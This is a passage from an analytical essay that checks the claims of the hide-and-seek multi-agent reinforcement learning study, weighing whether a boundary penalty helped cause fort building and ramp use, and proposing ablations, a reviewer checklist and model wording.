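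Kamal and colleagues report that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps instead of the original 25 million. But the original figure counts episodes of 240 steps, so the comparison should be with six billion steps. Even with that correction, the results are hard to compare because the two experiments reward different things. Kamal and colleagues also count "ramp use" as achieved because their seekers fly in through the windows. Their study shows that agents build shelters when rewarded for doing so, which falls well short of replicating the original experiment.

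In *AgentGarten* (2026), agents built on pretrained models play the game, with one hider against one seeker. They see only rendered images, act by writing short programs, and keep notes between rounds of five games. Hiders built shelters by round 4, and seekers used a ramp to cross walls by round 10, or within about 50 games. This result can't settle the question about the penalty, because the agents don't learn from a reward function and their pretraining already covered what doors and ramps are for.

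### A verdict on each claim

| Claim by Baker and colleagues | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agents go through as many as six strategies | Three runs with object counts, and six stages in two further versions | Strong |
| No explicit incentive to interact with objects | The reward list | True of the main game, false of the quadrant |
| The hide-and-seek objective is the only supervision | The −10 penalty | Wrong as worded, though disclosed |
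| The strategies result solely from competition | Two to six stages under the same competition | Contradicted |
| The sequence is fairly robust if the environment is randomised | Six stages in all three versions with random walls, and no test of the penalty | Partial |
| Scale plays a critical role | Small batches failed within the episodes allowed | Strong for that amount of training |
| Hiders divide their labour efficiently | Teams of two and three lock 25% and 36% more boxes than one hider | Partial |
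| Competition leads to more human-relevant behaviour than rewards for novelty | Object movement and five transfer tests | Partial |

The division of labour is less impressive than it sounds, because going from one hider to two increases the number of locked boxes by only a quarter. The limited supply of boxes may partly explain the small increase.

For the last claim, Baker and colleagues compared their agents with agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. The novelty-trained agents moved objects around without any clear purpose. The researchers then retrained both kinds on five new tasks. On three of them, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the novelty-trained agents and untrained ones. When building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than untrained agents, so they couldn't readily apply what they had learned about building forts to a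 new task.

Forts, ramp use and box surfing emerged under the working definition, since no term in the main game refers to them or directly rewards them. Their cause is less certain. Competition in a suitable arena produced them, and the penalty may have contributed.

### The run that would settle the rest

Nobody has reported training agents in the main game with only the −10 penalty removed. A reasonable test would compare ten runs with the penalty and ten without. Each run should last well beyond the 132 million episodes that the standard agents needed to reach ramp defence. Reaching that point took 34 hours per run on OpenAI's system, so 20 runs would take at least 28 days one after another.

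The arena's outer walls also need testing, because if Dharna and colleagues are right that the designers added the walls and the penalty to fix the same problem, either could be enough alone. The best design would train agents with both, with each alone, and with neither. Two useful measures are the share of scoring steps that hiders spend hidden behind locked boxes inside the square and the share they spend hidden outside it.

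If hiders build forts equally often without the penalty, the original account stands with one word removed. If they mostly run away, fort building depends on the penalty. If they build forts at first but escape once the seekers learn to climb in, the game itself explains the first three stages, and the later ones depend on the penalty.

A test that takes less compute is to remove the penalty for leaving the play area from hiders already trained to build forts, then check whether a hider earns more reward by running away. The test should begin with episodes that have only one hider, because in a larger team a hider that runs away still loses reward when a teammate is seen.

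The practical obstacles are moderate. OpenAI released the environment code and some trained policies. The code adds rewards as separate layers, so removing one should be a small change. However, the code is archived, and the release doesn't include the training system. In May 2024 a user asked on OpenAI's code page whether anyone could reproduce the training, and the question was left open.

### A checklist for authors and reviewers

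1. Does the paper list every reward, penalty, episode ending and reward-free phase, with its size, its recipient and how often it applies?
2. Does any term name the behaviour or directly pay for it?
3. What else could agents have done to earn the task reward, and which terms or rules prevent it?
4. What did the designers change after watching earlier versions, and what had the agents been doing?
5. Did anyone train agents without each suspect term, in the same game that the claim is about?
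6. If the behaviour disappeared, did anyone also remove the term from agents that had already learned it?
7. How many independent runs were there, and what happened in the ones without the behaviour?
8. If the agents were pretrained, how often did they show the behaviour before training?
9. Is there an ablation behind every "only", "solely" and "because"?

Authors who can't answer the fifth question can still publish an interesting result if their wording reflects that uncertainty. The numbers in these examples are invented.

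| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| Strong: new agents learn the behaviour without the term | "Hiders built forts in nine of ten runs with the boundary penalty and in nine of ten without it. In this arena, they don't need the penalty to learn this." |
| Partial: trained agents keep the behaviour without the term, but new agents seldom learn it | "Trained hiders went on building forts after we removed the penalty, but only two of ten new populations learned to build them without it. The penalty helped hiders find a strategy that pays without it." |
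| Absent: nobody removed the term | "Hiders learned to build forts with a reward for staying hidden and a penalty for leaving the arena. We did not test whether they would do so without the penalty." |
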